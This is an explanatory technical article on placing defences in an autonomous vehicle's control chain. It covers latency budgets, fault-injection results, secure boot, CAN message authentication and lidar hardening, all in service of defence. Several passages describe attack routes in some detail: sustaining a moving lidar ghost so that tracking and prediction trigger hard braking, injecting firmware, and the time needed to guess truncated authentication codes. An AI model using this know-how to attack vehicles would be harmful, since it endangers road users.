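# Where to place defences in an autonomous vehicle's control architecture

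## What happens between a sensor reading and a turn of the wheel?

An autonomous vehicle's computers steer, brake and accelerate it based on what its sensors measure. A chain of programs connects the sensors to the wheels. Each program works on the output of the one before it, so a false value near the start can cause a wrong turn of the wheel. Engineers can try to prevent this by putting simple tests next to the hardware, filtering the estimates in the middle of the chain, or adding a second controller near its end. Money, computing power and time per decision are limited, and how best to divide them depends on where errors arise and which of them would affect the vehicle's movement.

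An example car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It carries a camera, a radar, a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite positioning receiver, an inertial sensor for acceleration and rotation, and wheel-speed sensors. Its software updates every 0.1 s. The car covers 2 m between updates and needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 m, to stop. The 0.1 s interval is realistic. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) describes a self-driving car that issues commands ten times a second, and *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100 ms cycle on a production computer from Sony Honda Mobility.

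### From laser pulse to brake pressure

Suppose a slower vehicle is 60 m ahead. The lidar sends out a pulse and the echo returns 0.4 millionths of a second later, the time light takes to travel 120 m there and back. That echo becomes one point in a scan. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) describes a vehicle whose lidar delivers 115,200 points per scan. A driver program on the main computer packs the scan into a message, and middleware, the software that carries messages between programs, delivers it to the stages that need it.

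One of these is localisation, which works out where the car is. Autoware's *Localization*, part of the manual of an open-source driving package, describes a typical method. A scan matcher fits the new scan to a stored map, while a second program combines data from the inertial sensor with the vehicle's own speed reading. A Kalman filter, which predicts the car's next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, then fuses the two results. Many cars feed satellite positioning into the same estimate. Localisation often runs on its own schedule. In Baidu Apollo, another open-source package, it runs at a fixed interval, in parallel with the main path from lidar to control, according to *COLA* (2023). An inertial sensor can fill the gaps between lidar and satellite fixes, and *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the achievable rate as 200 updates a second.

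Object detection uses the same scan to identify what else is on the road. A neural network takes the lidar points, usually with camera images and radar returns, and produces a list of objects with their positions and sizes. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate or list is called sensor fusion. Tracking then links detections in successive frames that seem to be the same object and calculates its speed, which a single lidar scan doesn't contain. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks from 60 m to 59 m in 0.1 s, the gap is closing at 10 m/s, so the vehicle ahead must be moving at about 10 m/s.

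Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. Planning then picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions. In Saito and colleagues' system, the plan is a list of 50 points covering the next five seconds. The control stage turns the plan into a target steering angle and acceleration. In Autoware's *Control component design*, a command gate chooses whether to pass on the command from the automatic controller, a human operator or an emergency manoeuvre. According to Autoware's *Vehicle Interface*, an adapter converts the acceleration into pedal positions or brake pressure, and the command travels to the vehicle over a network such as CAN. The vehicle's own control units move the brakes and steering, and also handle anti-lock braking and stability control.

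Most of the chain runs on one powerful computer. In the production unit of Saito and colleagues, accelerators run the neural networks, ordinary processor cores handle tracking and fusion, and the signal flow ends at a separate vehicle-side unit. *A Scaled Three-Vehicle Platooning Platform* (2026) similarly divides the work in its model cars, with a large processor for perception and decision-making and a small microcontroller, running a real-time operating system, to drive the actuators. Perception needs a lot of computation but tolerates some variation in timing, while actuators need consistent timing.

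Some newer cars no longer keep all the stages separate. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a trajectory without a separate planner, and Saito and colleagues run one beside the modular chain. Their car normally follows the end-to-end trajectory, while the modular chain checks the route and traffic rules and takes over lane selection when the two conflict on these. Autoware's *Architecture design* also places AI planning next to the older rule-based planner. The end-to-end path in Saito's car branches off inside the perception stage, so a defence that filters the finished object list would not affect it.

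### Three places for a defence

Authors divide a vehicle into layers in different ways. The usual division has three parts: sense, plan and act. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this division hides much of what an attacker can reach, and adds the environment and the middleware as separate parts. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) counts seven layers, from the driver's controls to a coordinator that oversees the rest, and does not present its scheme as universal. For dividing a budget, it is more useful to group tests by where they sit and what they compare, which gives three layers.

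A low-level integrity check is a test near the hardware that needs little computation and checks whether software, messages, timing or commands are unaltered and within limits. Autoware's command gate contains one that limits abnormal values, such as a sudden change of steering. Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes* describes another, a timeout on old inputs. These checks are mostly at the two ends of the chain, but they can also protect the messages and program files in between.

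An intermediate filter works between sensing and planning, comparing measurements or detected objects with a prediction, each other or physical limits. A small example is the position filter in TIER IV's *ekf localizer*, which measures how far a new position fix lies from its own prediction, allowing for the uncertainty in both, and skips the fix if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A redundant high-level controller is a second planner or controller that can replace, outvote or veto the first. The paired trajectories in Saito's car are an example.

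The borders between the layers are a little arbitrary. Autoware groups automatic emergency braking with its control checkers, close to the actuators, but here it belongs in the top layer because it assesses the traffic situation and can override the planner. Other defences fit none of the three layers. For example, a satellite receiver with better protection against forged signals improves the input data but doesn't check any later step.

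| Stage | Usual computer | Updates per second | Defence layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sensor electronics, then main computer | Camera 30 and lidar 20 in Saito and colleagues; camera 42–120 and lidar 10 in He and Shi | Low-level integrity checks |
| Localisation | Main computer | 7.5–9.5 in He and Shi; up to 200 with an inertial sensor | Intermediate filters |
| Detection and tracking | Accelerators and processor cores of the main computer | 10 in Saito and colleagues | Intermediate filters |
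| Prediction and planning | Main computer | 10 in Saito and colleagues | Redundant high-level controllers |
| Control | Main computer in Autoware | About 33 by default in Autoware | Redundant high-level controllers, with low-level checks on the outgoing command |
| Actuation | The vehicle's own control units | Autoware leaves the response speed to the vehicle | Low-level integrity checks |

### Five causes of trouble

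A random hardware fault can occur in any chip, cable or motor, so it can enter at any stage. For example, if the computer stores a steering target of 2 degrees as a whole number and a stray particle flips one bit, the target may become 34 degrees, even though the program is correct and nobody has attacked the car.

Software errors arise wherever code runs or one program passes data to another. If a program reads a lidar scan from shared memory while another program is still writing it, the reader can get part of the new scan and part of an old one. The transport built by He and Shi prevents this by delivering only finished scans. Timing mistakes also cause problems. When Saito and colleagues ran their chain without synchronising the sensors, later stages started at irregular times, and some ran too long while others stopped before finishing.

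An attacker with access to the vehicle's computers or networks can tamper with the software or messages at any program or link they can reach. Curran and colleagues describe an attack in which injected firmware code changed sensor data on its way into Apollo's perception software, causing emergency braking in some cases and collisions in others. Replaying recorded scene data also caused accidents.

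Spoofing needs no such access. The attacker sends a sensor a false physical signal, and the sensor reports it as a real measurement. If a laser pulse reaches the lidar 0.4 microseconds after it sends its own, the lidar records a point 60 m away, even if nothing is there. Because the error enters at the front of the sensor, the messages that carry it are genuine and on time.

A sensor can correctly measure a physical object built to mislead perception, in which case the first error occurs at the detection stage. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment in which Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car. The lidar recorded real surfaces, but the detector misread them, which led to a wrong prediction and then hard braking to yield to a car that was standing still.

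### Which errors reach the brakes

An error from any of these causes does harm only if it survives every later stage. The corrupted steering target may last only until the next command overwrites it, about 0.03 s later. A ghost object that appears in only one scan may never become a track. The position filter may reject a forged fix that is too far from its prediction, and the camera may still detect a vehicle that an attacker has erased from the lidar data. Curran and colleagues complain that many attack papers show a fooled detector without testing whether the car would have done anything dangerous.

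Zhang and colleagues trace the whole route with a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes represent physical attacks, errors inside the system, and consequences on the road. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can pass. An arrow may start from several nodes, which lets the graph represent fusion, where errors from several sensors combine. Nodes also have attributes, such as continuity, which is low if the error lasts a single frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it appears in every frame. Another attribute records how close the error is to the victim vehicle.

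Their worked example is a lidar attack that makes the car brake hard for a fake vehicle ahead. On the direct route, the software interprets false lidar points as an object. If that object remains after the software merges lidar and camera data, the planner brakes for it. But the graph's rules allow hard braking only for something close by, and placing a false object within 5 m of a modern lidar is difficult, so the direct route often fails in practice.

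An attacker can avoid this difficulty by a less direct route, creating a moving ghost at medium range and sustaining it over many frames, though not necessarily all of them. Under the rules, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high because a tracker bridges short gaps in detection. Prediction then projects the track forward until it comes close to the car, and the planner brakes for a conflict that exists only in the forecast. Tracking and prediction make driving smoother and safer in ordinary traffic, but here they turn an intermittent, distant error into an urgent one.

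The graph is qualitative. Two experts drew a version for each attack by hand and then reconciled their differences, and the labels are coarse. It can therefore show where an attack's route might be blocked, but not how often an attack would get through.

To see how the longer route works, suppose the ghost appears 25 m ahead of the example car, apparently moving at 5 m/s. The gap closes at 15 m/s, so the forecast gap falls below 5 m in 1.3 s, although the attacker has not placed any points that close. To avoid a collision, the car must slow by 15 m/s within 25 m, which requires a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 25), or 4.5 m/s², three quarters of what its brakes can deliver.

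The planner could wait for more evidence before it brakes, but not for long. At 6 m/s² the car needs 18.75 m to shed those 15 m/s, so the gap can shrink by 6.25 m before braking must start, which takes 0.42 s. That allows four more updates, ignoring the time the software itself needs. After a fifth, the car would have to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. A filter that waited half a second would have five more scans to identify a ghost, but if the object were a real tractor, revealed at 25 m when a lorry ahead changed lane, the car would hit it.

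## How much time and computing can a defence use at each layer?

If a command has to wait for a check, the car stops later. Suppose the car travels at speed v, brakes at a constant deceleration a, and needs a time t between sensing an obstacle and applying the brakes. Its stopping distance is then

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance, 33 m for the example car, and vt is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Extra delay lengthens only vt, so it adds the speed multiplied by the delay to the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, 81 ms adds 1.6 m and 446 ms adds 8.9 m. To stop in the same distance despite the extra 446 ms, the car would have to brake at 8.2 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². At 5 m/s the same delay adds only 2.2 m, so a slow shuttle can run checks that would take too long in a car on a main road.

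A defence can avoid the delay by running beside the main program on its own processor, but this takes extra hardware and power. It can also let a command through and raise an alarm afterwards, but by then any bad command will already have reached the actuators.

The update cycle also limits how much time a defence can use. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which localisation has a 20 ms deadline and separate timers trigger perception every 100 ms and control every 30 ms. A check inside a stage, and any authentication of the stage's messages, must share this time with the stage's own work. A 5 ms filter would use a quarter of the localisation deadline but a twentieth of the perception cycle.

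### Bit flips in Autoware

*VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compares the overhead of several defences on the same driving software. It proposes Vulnerability-Adaptive Protection (VAP), which protects each part of the software according to how easily a fault in it reaches the output.

Researchers injected random bit flips, each in a single computing cycle, into the processors running Autoware. They assumed that error-correcting codes already protect the memory and that a restart deals with a crashed program, which leaves silent errors, where a program carries on with a wrong number. They then measured the error propagation rate, which is the share of injected faults that change the software's final output compared with a fault-free run.

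Autoware consists of many programs, called nodes. The nodes that process sensor data typically took tens of milliseconds: 42.2 ms for camera detection, 15.5 ms for lidar detection and 35.2 ms for matching the scan to the map. Three control nodes took less than 0.1 ms each, but faults in them spread far more easily. The error propagation rate was 20.3% for the node that steers along the planned path, 70.8% for the node that smooths the commands, and 80.2% for the gate that passes them on.

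An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *BRAUM* (Gan, Whatmough and colleagues, 2022), shows why. They made 14,196 error injections into 23 Autoware nodes, and no error in a perception node changed the command to the actuators. When they moved up to 80 points in lidar scans of roughly 900 to 4,000 points, the remaining points were enough for the next stage. Sensor fusion removed other errors by discarding faulty camera detections that matched nothing in the lidar data. A later step added the raw lidar points to the obstacle map, so an obstacle could stay on the map after its detection had disappeared.

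A command leaving the gate passes through no such step. The smoothing node just before the gate has a low-pass filter, which weakens sudden changes, but the filter stopped only some of the small errors and none of the large ones. However, Gan and colleagues point out that later commands would probably correct a brief error, so the propagation rate overstates the danger.

### What each defence costs

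Wan and colleagues tested four established defences and a mixture of their own:

- Anomaly detection compares a node's output with its recent values. If the new value is an outlier, the detector replaces it or runs the node again.
- Temporal redundancy runs the same code twice on the same hardware.
- Triple modular redundancy runs it on three computers and takes the majority result.
- Checkpointing uses a second computer to detect faults and regularly saves the state of the programs, so that they can return to a state from before the fault.
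- The mixed scheme uses anomaly detection for perception and localisation. For planning and control, it duplicates the processor core and keeps a queue of recent messages from which a faulty node can restart.

The last column below converts the added delay into extra stopping distance for the example car.

| Scheme | Latency | Computer power | Change in computing energy | Error propagation rate | Extra distance at 20 m/s |
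|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 164 ms | 175 W | – | 46.5% | – |
| Anomaly detection | 245 ms | 175 W | +33.14% | 24.2% | 1.6 m |
| Temporal redundancy | 347 ms | 175 W | +75.24% | 11.7% | 3.7 m |
| Triple modular redundancy | 164 ms | 473 W | +170.29% | 0% | 0 m |
| Checkpointing | 610 ms | 324 W | +91.52% | 0% | 8.9 m |
| Mixed scheme | 173 ms | 175 W | +4.09% | 0% | 0.2 m |

These delays can decide whether the car hits something. In the earlier case of a tractor revealed 25 m ahead, the car was closing at 15 m/s and had 0.42 s before it needed to brake. An unprotected chain that takes 164 ms leaves about 0.25 s to spare, and temporal redundancy leaves 0.07 s. With checkpointing, the car brakes too late and hits the tractor at a relative speed of about 6 m/s.

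Triple modular redundancy adds no delay, but it needs two more sets of processors. It cut driving time per charge from 7.74 to 5.59 hours in the small vehicle that Wan and colleagues used for their energy figures, which has a 6 kWh battery and needs only 600 W to drive. A larger car would lose much less. If the example car uses 10 kW at 20 m/s, the extra 298 W shortens its driving time by about 3%, and the price of the extra computers probably matters more. Some manufacturers do pay for redundant hardware. In a University of Rochester article, Yuhao Zhu, a co-author of both studies, gave Tesla's use of two self-driving chips as an example of "one-size-fits-all" protection.

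### Why the mixed scheme was cheap

Anomaly detection added 81 ms in total. Planning accounted for 71 ms of that, rising from 35 to 106 ms, while perception gained 6 ms, localisation 3 ms and control 1 ms. The mixed scheme adds 9 ms because it keeps the software checks on perception and localisation but drops them from planning and control.

Software checks worked well on perception because its outputs usually change gradually from one frame to the next, so the detector rarely flagged a correct value as a fault. Planning and control, however, have to make sudden changes. If a child runs into the road, the correct command may jump from gentle acceleration to full braking, and a detector designed for gradual change flags the jump as an outlier. It may then rerun the planner unnecessarily or replace the braking command with an average of recent commands. Such false alarms caused 97.3% of the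 protection failures in the command gate.

Duplicated hardware avoids this problem because it compares two results for the same input. If both cores compute full braking, the results match, however sudden the change is. The control code is also so small that running a second copy takes little computing.

Wan and colleagues also argue that software checks add too much overhead for such small nodes. The overhead is large only relative to the node's own running time. Gan and colleagues measured an overhead of 50.1% for checking the command gate, but the node took less than 0.6 ms on their computer, so the check added at most 0.3 ms, or 6 mm of travel at 20 m/s. False alarms are a much better reason to prefer hardware for these nodes.

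Part of the saving comes from the method rather than the placement of the defences, because the checkpointing in the comparison halts the programs and writes their state to storage, while the mixed scheme only queues messages. A fairer test would also have applied message queuing to the whole chain. The overhead of the duplicated core, which Wan and colleagues call negligible, also depends on whether the computer has a spare core.

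The error propagation rate doesn't account for how often a fault would strike each node. A stray particle is unlikely to strike during the 0.1 ms that a control node runs, and the scan matcher runs at least 350 times longer. Gan and colleagues measured propagation rates of 23.4% for the scan matcher and 17.8% for the path-following node. If bit flips arrive at a constant rate and matter only while a node is running, the scan matcher would cause about 100 times as many corrupted outputs as the command gate. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores values that a node keeps between runs and differences between processors. Duplicating the control core can still make sense because it takes so little computing, but the estimate suggests that localisation deserves more protection than its place near the front of the chain implies.

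### What zero per cent means

The 0% in the table applies only to the faults that Wan and colleagues injected. If 3,000 random faults produce no corrupted output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the 95% confidence level. Their claim that the result can satisfy ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for car electronics, is too strong. ASIL-D also covers permanent hardware faults and design errors, which the experiment did not include.

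The result also covers only random bit flips, so it doesn't show where to defend against false inputs. A bit flip might displace a few lidar points in one scan, and the remaining points mask the error. They don't mask a ghost vehicle that an attacker sustains from scan to scan. Comparing the outputs of two processor cores won't expose the ghost if both receive the same scans, and a detector that looks for sudden changes may miss it if it moves smoothly.

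Gan and colleagues imitated attacks by changing the output of one node at a time, for example by deleting a detected object. Fusion could repair the wrong camera result because the lidar data stayed correct. Their 0% for perception therefore depends on a second, uncorrupted source.

### Computers in current vehicles

The chain that Wan and colleagues measured took 164 ms, but some newer driving networks take much longer, even on recent hardware. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports an average of 1.71 s for the SimWAM model on a vehicle's Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots and vehicles. A faster way of computing the trajectory reduced this to 0.87 s, and the example car would travel 17 m in that time. A car that used such a model for every decision would have almost no time left for a check that delays the command.

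In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a model that controls a robot arm took 440 ms on Orin and 144 ms on Orin's successor, Thor. The longer delay on Orin reduced the arm's success rate from 80% to 30%.

Memory bandwidth is the main limit on running large networks on the Jetson AGX Thor. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists Thor at 250 trillion operations a second, with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a power rating of 130 W. An RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card rated at 575 W, performs slightly fewer operations a second but has 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth. The theoretical minimum time to run the same rover model is 108 ms on the desktop card and 340 ms on Thor, where memory bandwidth is the limit.

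Memory bandwidth affects which defences fit. Suppose a second planner is a network with two billion parameters of two bytes each. Thor needs about 15 ms just to read them once, and the main network has to share the same memory during that time. A filter that compares 50 detected objects with their predicted positions reads only a few kilobytes and can run on one ordinary processor core. The closely related IGX Thor has 14 such cores, according to *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026).

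### The budget changes with the load

A defence shares its computer with many other programs. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed five driving models on a full-size vehicle while it was parked. They ran each model alone, then with the cameras, localisation and logging it needs for driving, and finally with the vehicle's standard start-up, which also runs three display tools. These are the median times per plan:

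| Driving model | Alone | With driving programs | With display tools too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 ms | 976 ms | 1,133 ms |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 509 ms | 598 ms | 980 ms |
| ReCogDrive | 627 ms | 741 ms | 1,334 ms |
| WAM-Flow | 900 ms | 1,207 ms | 2,657 ms |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1,337 ms | 2,014 ms | 4,531 ms |

The full set of background programs delayed DriveVLA-W0 by 471 ms, more than checkpointing delayed Autoware. Closing the display tools and one camera program removed most of this delay, so an engineer who needs time for defences might start there. Laboratory timings were also a poor guide to speed on the vehicle, where three of the five models, even when running alone, were 15% to 39% slower than on a laboratory computer with the same type of graphics processor.

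A network's computing time can also be a small part of the total delay. Huang and colleagues tested a smaller model, LTF, which computed a plan in 0.06 s. However, 0.77 s passed between the oldest camera image and the finished plan, mostly because one side camera delivered its images late. Fixing that camera would save far more time than removing a 9 ms check.

They then deliberately delayed LTF's plans while the car drove at up to 4 m/s. With 0.5 s of added delay the car still drove smoothly, with 1 s the steering became jerky, and with 2 s the car left its lane. Delay can therefore make a car unsafe even when there is nothing to stop for.

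There is less direct evidence of how the budget changes on the road. For LTF, 95% of plans had a delay of at most 0.77 s with the car parked and 0.81 s while driving. That increase is small, but most of LTF's delay was spent waiting for cameras, so a busy processor would have little effect on it. Other programs should vary more because, as Yano and Azumi explain, their running time depends on the number of objects, the density of the lidar points, the state of the hardware and what else is running. At a crowded junction, a filter on detected objects has more objects to check and probably less time to check them.

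In *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026) put extra load on a processor running an object detector, and the detector's 95th-percentile delay rose by a factor of about 2.5. They used an Apple M5 rather than a vehicle computer, so the exact factor may not carry over. If it did, control in Wan and colleagues' measurements would go from 2 to 5 ms, still well within its 30 ms cycle, but perception would go from 58 to 145 ms and overrun its 100 ms cycle even without a filter.

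The problem would be worse if the load rose just as the sensors failed, for example because localisation needed more computing in poor visibility. Roy and colleagues looked for this in eight recorded drives through bad weather. After correcting for the number of tests and repeating the one promising result, they found no link in any of the 24 tests. They estimated the load from indirect measures such as the number of detections, so a real vehicle could still behave differently.

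A designer can't remove this uncertainty by measuring the slowest cycle and adding a margin. Yano and Azumi warn that such a margin can still be too small, while a guaranteed upper limit would be so cautious that it left much of the computer's capacity unused. They conclude that the system will occasionally miss deadlines and that the emergency-stop program must be certain to run when it does. In the Autoware configuration they describe, the position filter and parts of planning and control run on both the main computer and a separate control unit.

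A small control unit can run some of these jobs. If it ran code 30 times more slowly than the computer Wan and colleagues used, their three control nodes would take less than 9 ms of each 30 ms cycle, which leaves time for limit checks on every command. Perception would take 1.7 s, so a backup that needs its own view of the road would need a much more powerful computer.

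## What do low-level integrity checks catch?

Low-level integrity checks compare files, messages, timing and commands with references that engineers fixed in advance. Because the checks don't use information about the road, they take little computation, but they can't determine whether a command suits the traffic.

### Software before and after start-up

Secure boot checks the software each time a computer starts. The processor first runs a short program from memory that cannot be rewritten. This program calculates a hash of the next program's file. A hash is a fixed-length number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The first program then uses the manufacturer's public key to check the digital signature on that hash. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce a valid signature, so a valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved exactly this file. Each program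 checks the next one in the same way, up to the driving software. If a check fails, the computer rejects the file and may load a known good copy instead.

Secure boot adds a delay only when the computer starts. If a processor hashes 500 MB per second, checking a 50 MB program takes 0.1 s, and checking the two-billion-parameter planning network considered earlier, which fills 4 GB, takes 8 s. Tsai and colleagues list secure boot as a defence against rootkits, malicious programs that hide in the core of the operating system. It stops a rootkit only at the next start, and only if the rootkit has altered a file that the chain of checks covers. An old software version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the computer must also keep a record of the oldest version it may load. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cyber security, lists downgrading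 to such a version among the threats that manufacturers must consider.

Signed software can also contain mistakes that an attacker exploits after start-up. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that publishes common software standards, warns in *Explanation of Security Overview* (2025) that nearly all software projects contain such flaws. For example, a program written in C may copy a long text into a short block of memory and overwrite the memory that follows. An attacker who chooses the text can make the program run different instructions without changing the file on disk or its signature. AUTOSAR describes operating-system protections, such as preventing a program from both writing to and executing the same memory. It also recommends isolating programs from each other so that one compromised program can't take over the rest. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule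 it out.

Run-time hashing repeats the file check while the car drives. Tsai and colleagues tested this on a QCar, a small laboratory car. The car computed a SHA-256 hash of its object detector's weights and configuration files and compared it with a trusted value in protected storage. The attack changed these files, for example by altering the detection threshold, so that the car might fail to brake for an obstacle. When the hashes didn't match, the car switched to a verified backup detector, restored the original files and kept driving.

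The researchers tampered with the files five times under each condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s and with checks every 1, 3 or 5 s. The car detected every change, as expected, because two different files practically never have the same SHA-256 hash and the car's speed does not affect the comparison. The researchers report times for one run, in which the car detected the change within 0.030 s and restored the files in 0.002 s.

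Periodic checks will usually take longer to detect tampering. Tampering that begins just after a check can continue for almost the whole interval, and the average delay is half the interval. With checks every second, only 3% of randomly timed changes would come within 0.030 s of the next check. The tampering in the reported run began at 25.00 s, a multiple of both 1 s and 5 s, so it may have coincided with a scheduled check. At 20 m/s, the example car would travel up to 20 m before the next check if checks ran every second, and up to 100 m if they ran every 5 s.

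In another run, the researchers tampered with the software at 10 s, and the car stopped correctly at a stop sign at 20 s. Even the slowest schedule allows at least one check in those ten seconds. A harder test would have had the car reach the sign before the next check.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that frequently hashing every file may be impractical in a full-size vehicle, which runs dozens of software modules at once. They suggest hashing only safety-critical files, spreading the checks over time, or triggering them by events such as an update or a restart. Checking a file whenever it changes would remove most of the delay, but it still wouldn't cover the copy of the detector in working memory, which is the copy the car uses. Hashing also can't detect the laser that the same researchers used to blind the car's depth camera, because the laser doesn't change any files.

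### Messages between computers

A checksum detects accidental changes to a message. The sender calculates a short number from the contents and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the numbers differ. Random data passes a one-byte checksum about once in 256 times, but the usual formulas catch every single-bit error. The receiver will therefore detect a bit flip that changes a steering target from 2 degrees to 34 on the way to the steering unit. If the flip happens inside the control program, however, the sender calculates a correct checksum for 34 degrees and the receiver accepts it. An attacker can also attach a correct checksum to a false message, because the formula isn't secret.

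A receiver needs different tests to detect missing messages. It can use a running counter in each message to detect gaps and repeats, and a timeout to detect silence. If commands normally arrive every 30 ms, the steering unit might start its fallback after 100 ms without one, by which time the example car has travelled 2 m. A shorter timeout would start the fallback sooner, but ordinary variations in timing could also trigger it. Neither test detects old data in a new message. If a camera program keeps sending its last image with the current time attached, the messages look fresh, so the timestamp has to record when the camera took the image.

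Protecting a message against deliberate changes requires a secret. A message authentication code is a number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a copy of the key. The calculation can also include a counter, called a freshness value, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old message.

A message on a classic CAN network carries at most 8 bytes of data, so AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (release R24-11, 2024) allows the sender to transmit only part of the authentication code and part of the counter. Profile 1 uses 24 bits of the code and 8 bits of the counter. Profile 3, which the specification prescribes for CAN, uses 28 bits of the code and 4 bits of the counter. Both profiles take up 4 of the 8 bytes.

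Suppose a message contains a 16-bit steering target and a 16-bit acceleration target, and the sender's counter stands at 1,000,000. With Profile 1, the exchange works like this:

1. The sender joins a 16-bit identifier for the message, the 32 bits of data and the complete counter.
2. It uses the key and the AES-128 cipher to calculate a 128-bit code from this string, and keeps the first 24 bits.
3. It sends the data, the last 8 bits of the counter (which equal 64) and the shortened code, which together fill the 8 bytes. Then it adds one to the counter.
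4. The receiver last accepted counter value 999,999. The next value whose last 8 bits equal 64 is 1,000,000, so it uses this value to calculate the code itself and compares the first 24 bits.

If an attacker changes the steering target, the code the receiver calculates will almost certainly differ from the one in the message. If the attacker replays the previous message, its counter bits equal 63. The receiver reconstructs the full counter as the next value ending in those bits, which is 1,000,255 rather than the original 999,999, so it calculates a different code and rejects the message.

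An attacker without the key can still guess the code. A random guess at a 24-bit code is right about once in 16.8 million (2²⁴) tries. A CAN network running at 500 kbit/s carries roughly 4,000 such messages a second, so an attacker would need about 70 minutes on average to succeed once. With the 28-bit code of Profile 3, it would take about 19 hours. AUTOSAR cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that codes of 64 bits or more protect sufficiently against guessing, but a 64-bit code would fill the CAN message.

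A simple rate check makes the shorter codes much safer. The steering unit should receive about 33 commands a second, so it can treat thousands a second as an attack. At 33 guesses a second, the first success would take almost six days on average, and the next genuine command would replace the false one within 30 ms. However, a receiver may be set to repeat a failed check with the next valid counter value, and each repeat helps the attacker by giving a wrong code another chance to match.

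The protection also takes up message space, so data that used to fill one CAN message now needs two. The research institute Fraunhofer IPMS warns that AUTOSAR's method runs largely in software and can put a heavy load on the processor. The warning appears in a paper presenting CANsec, a newer protection scheme for CAN.

Counters can also cause failures. The 4 bits in Profile 3 repeat every 16 messages, or 0.48 s at the control rate. A receiver that misses 16 or more messages, perhaps while restarting, reconstructs the wrong counter and rejects genuine commands until the next synchronisation. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* identifies deficiencies in Profile 3 and proposes a profile that resynchronises faster. Profile 2, which AUTOSAR permits only where no synchronised counter exists, has no counter, so a recorded braking command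 would remain valid as long as the key does.

The sender and all receivers share the same key, so any receiver can forge messages. A compromised dashboard computer that only needs to read the car's speed could send false speeds to the other units. Digital signatures avoid this because only the sender holds the private key. However, as AUTOSAR notes, the sender can't shorten a signature, and even a compact one takes about 64 bytes, eight times the capacity of a classic CAN message.

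### Stalled programs and extreme commands

A watchdog is a hardware timer that restarts the processor unless the running program resets the timer before it runs out. Engineers might set the timer to 60 ms for a control program that runs every 30 ms. If the program gets stuck and the restart takes 200 ms, the car travels about 5 m without new commands. The timer costs very little, but another unit has to control the brakes and steering during the restart.

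Some watchdogs also restart a program that resets the timer too early, or that has not reached certain points in its code in the right order. These watchdogs catch a program that skips its calculations, but not one that does them on time and gets the wrong answer. A badly designed program can make the timer useless, for example if a separate routine keeps resetting it while the main calculation hangs.

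Command limits look at the answer. A range limit restricts the size of a command, and a rate limit restricts how much it may change from one cycle to the next. For steering, the range should depend on speed. When a car drives a steady curve, its sideways acceleration is roughly

a = v² tan(δ)/L

where δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 2.8 m and a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the largest allowed angle is about 19 degrees at 5 m/s but only 1.2 degrees at 20 m/s. The 34 degrees from the flipped bit exceed the limit at both speeds. A rate limit of 10 degrees per second would also contain the error. If the wheels were at 2 degrees in slow traffic, the faulty command could turn them only to 2.3 degrees before the next correct command arrived 30 ms later.

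These tests need only a few comparisons per command. They avoid the false alarms that made anomaly detection a poor fit for control, if engineers base the limits on what the vehicle can do rather than its recent behaviour. A braking limit, for example, has to allow a sudden jump to full braking. Limits that are too tight can block an emergency swerve.

### Hardening the lidar signal

A lidar can make its light pulses harder to imitate by randomising their timing. If it fires at regular intervals, an attacker can observe a few pulses, predict the next and time a false echo to match. Shifting each pulse by a random amount of up to 1 microsecond spreads the false points over 150 m, so they look like noise instead of a vehicle. Real echoes are unaffected because the lidar measures from the moment it fired.

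A pulse fingerprint is a pattern added to the lidar's light, such as two pulses separated by a secret gap. The lidar discards any echo without that gap. Checking for the gap requires more processing at the receiver, and dividing the permitted laser energy between two pulses may shorten the range.

According to Zhang and colleagues, spoofing has a limited effect because newer lidars have protections and an attacker can inject only a small number of points within a narrow angle. They still consider the moving ghost described earlier feasible.

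An attacker can hide a real vehicle without predicting the lidar's timing. To measure objects up to 200 m away, a lidar must wait 1.3 microseconds for each echo. If the attacker sends a million pulses a second, at least one arrives during every wait. Randomised timing scatters the resulting points, so they don't form a convincing fake object. But a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo in each direction may still discard the weaker one from the real vehicle.

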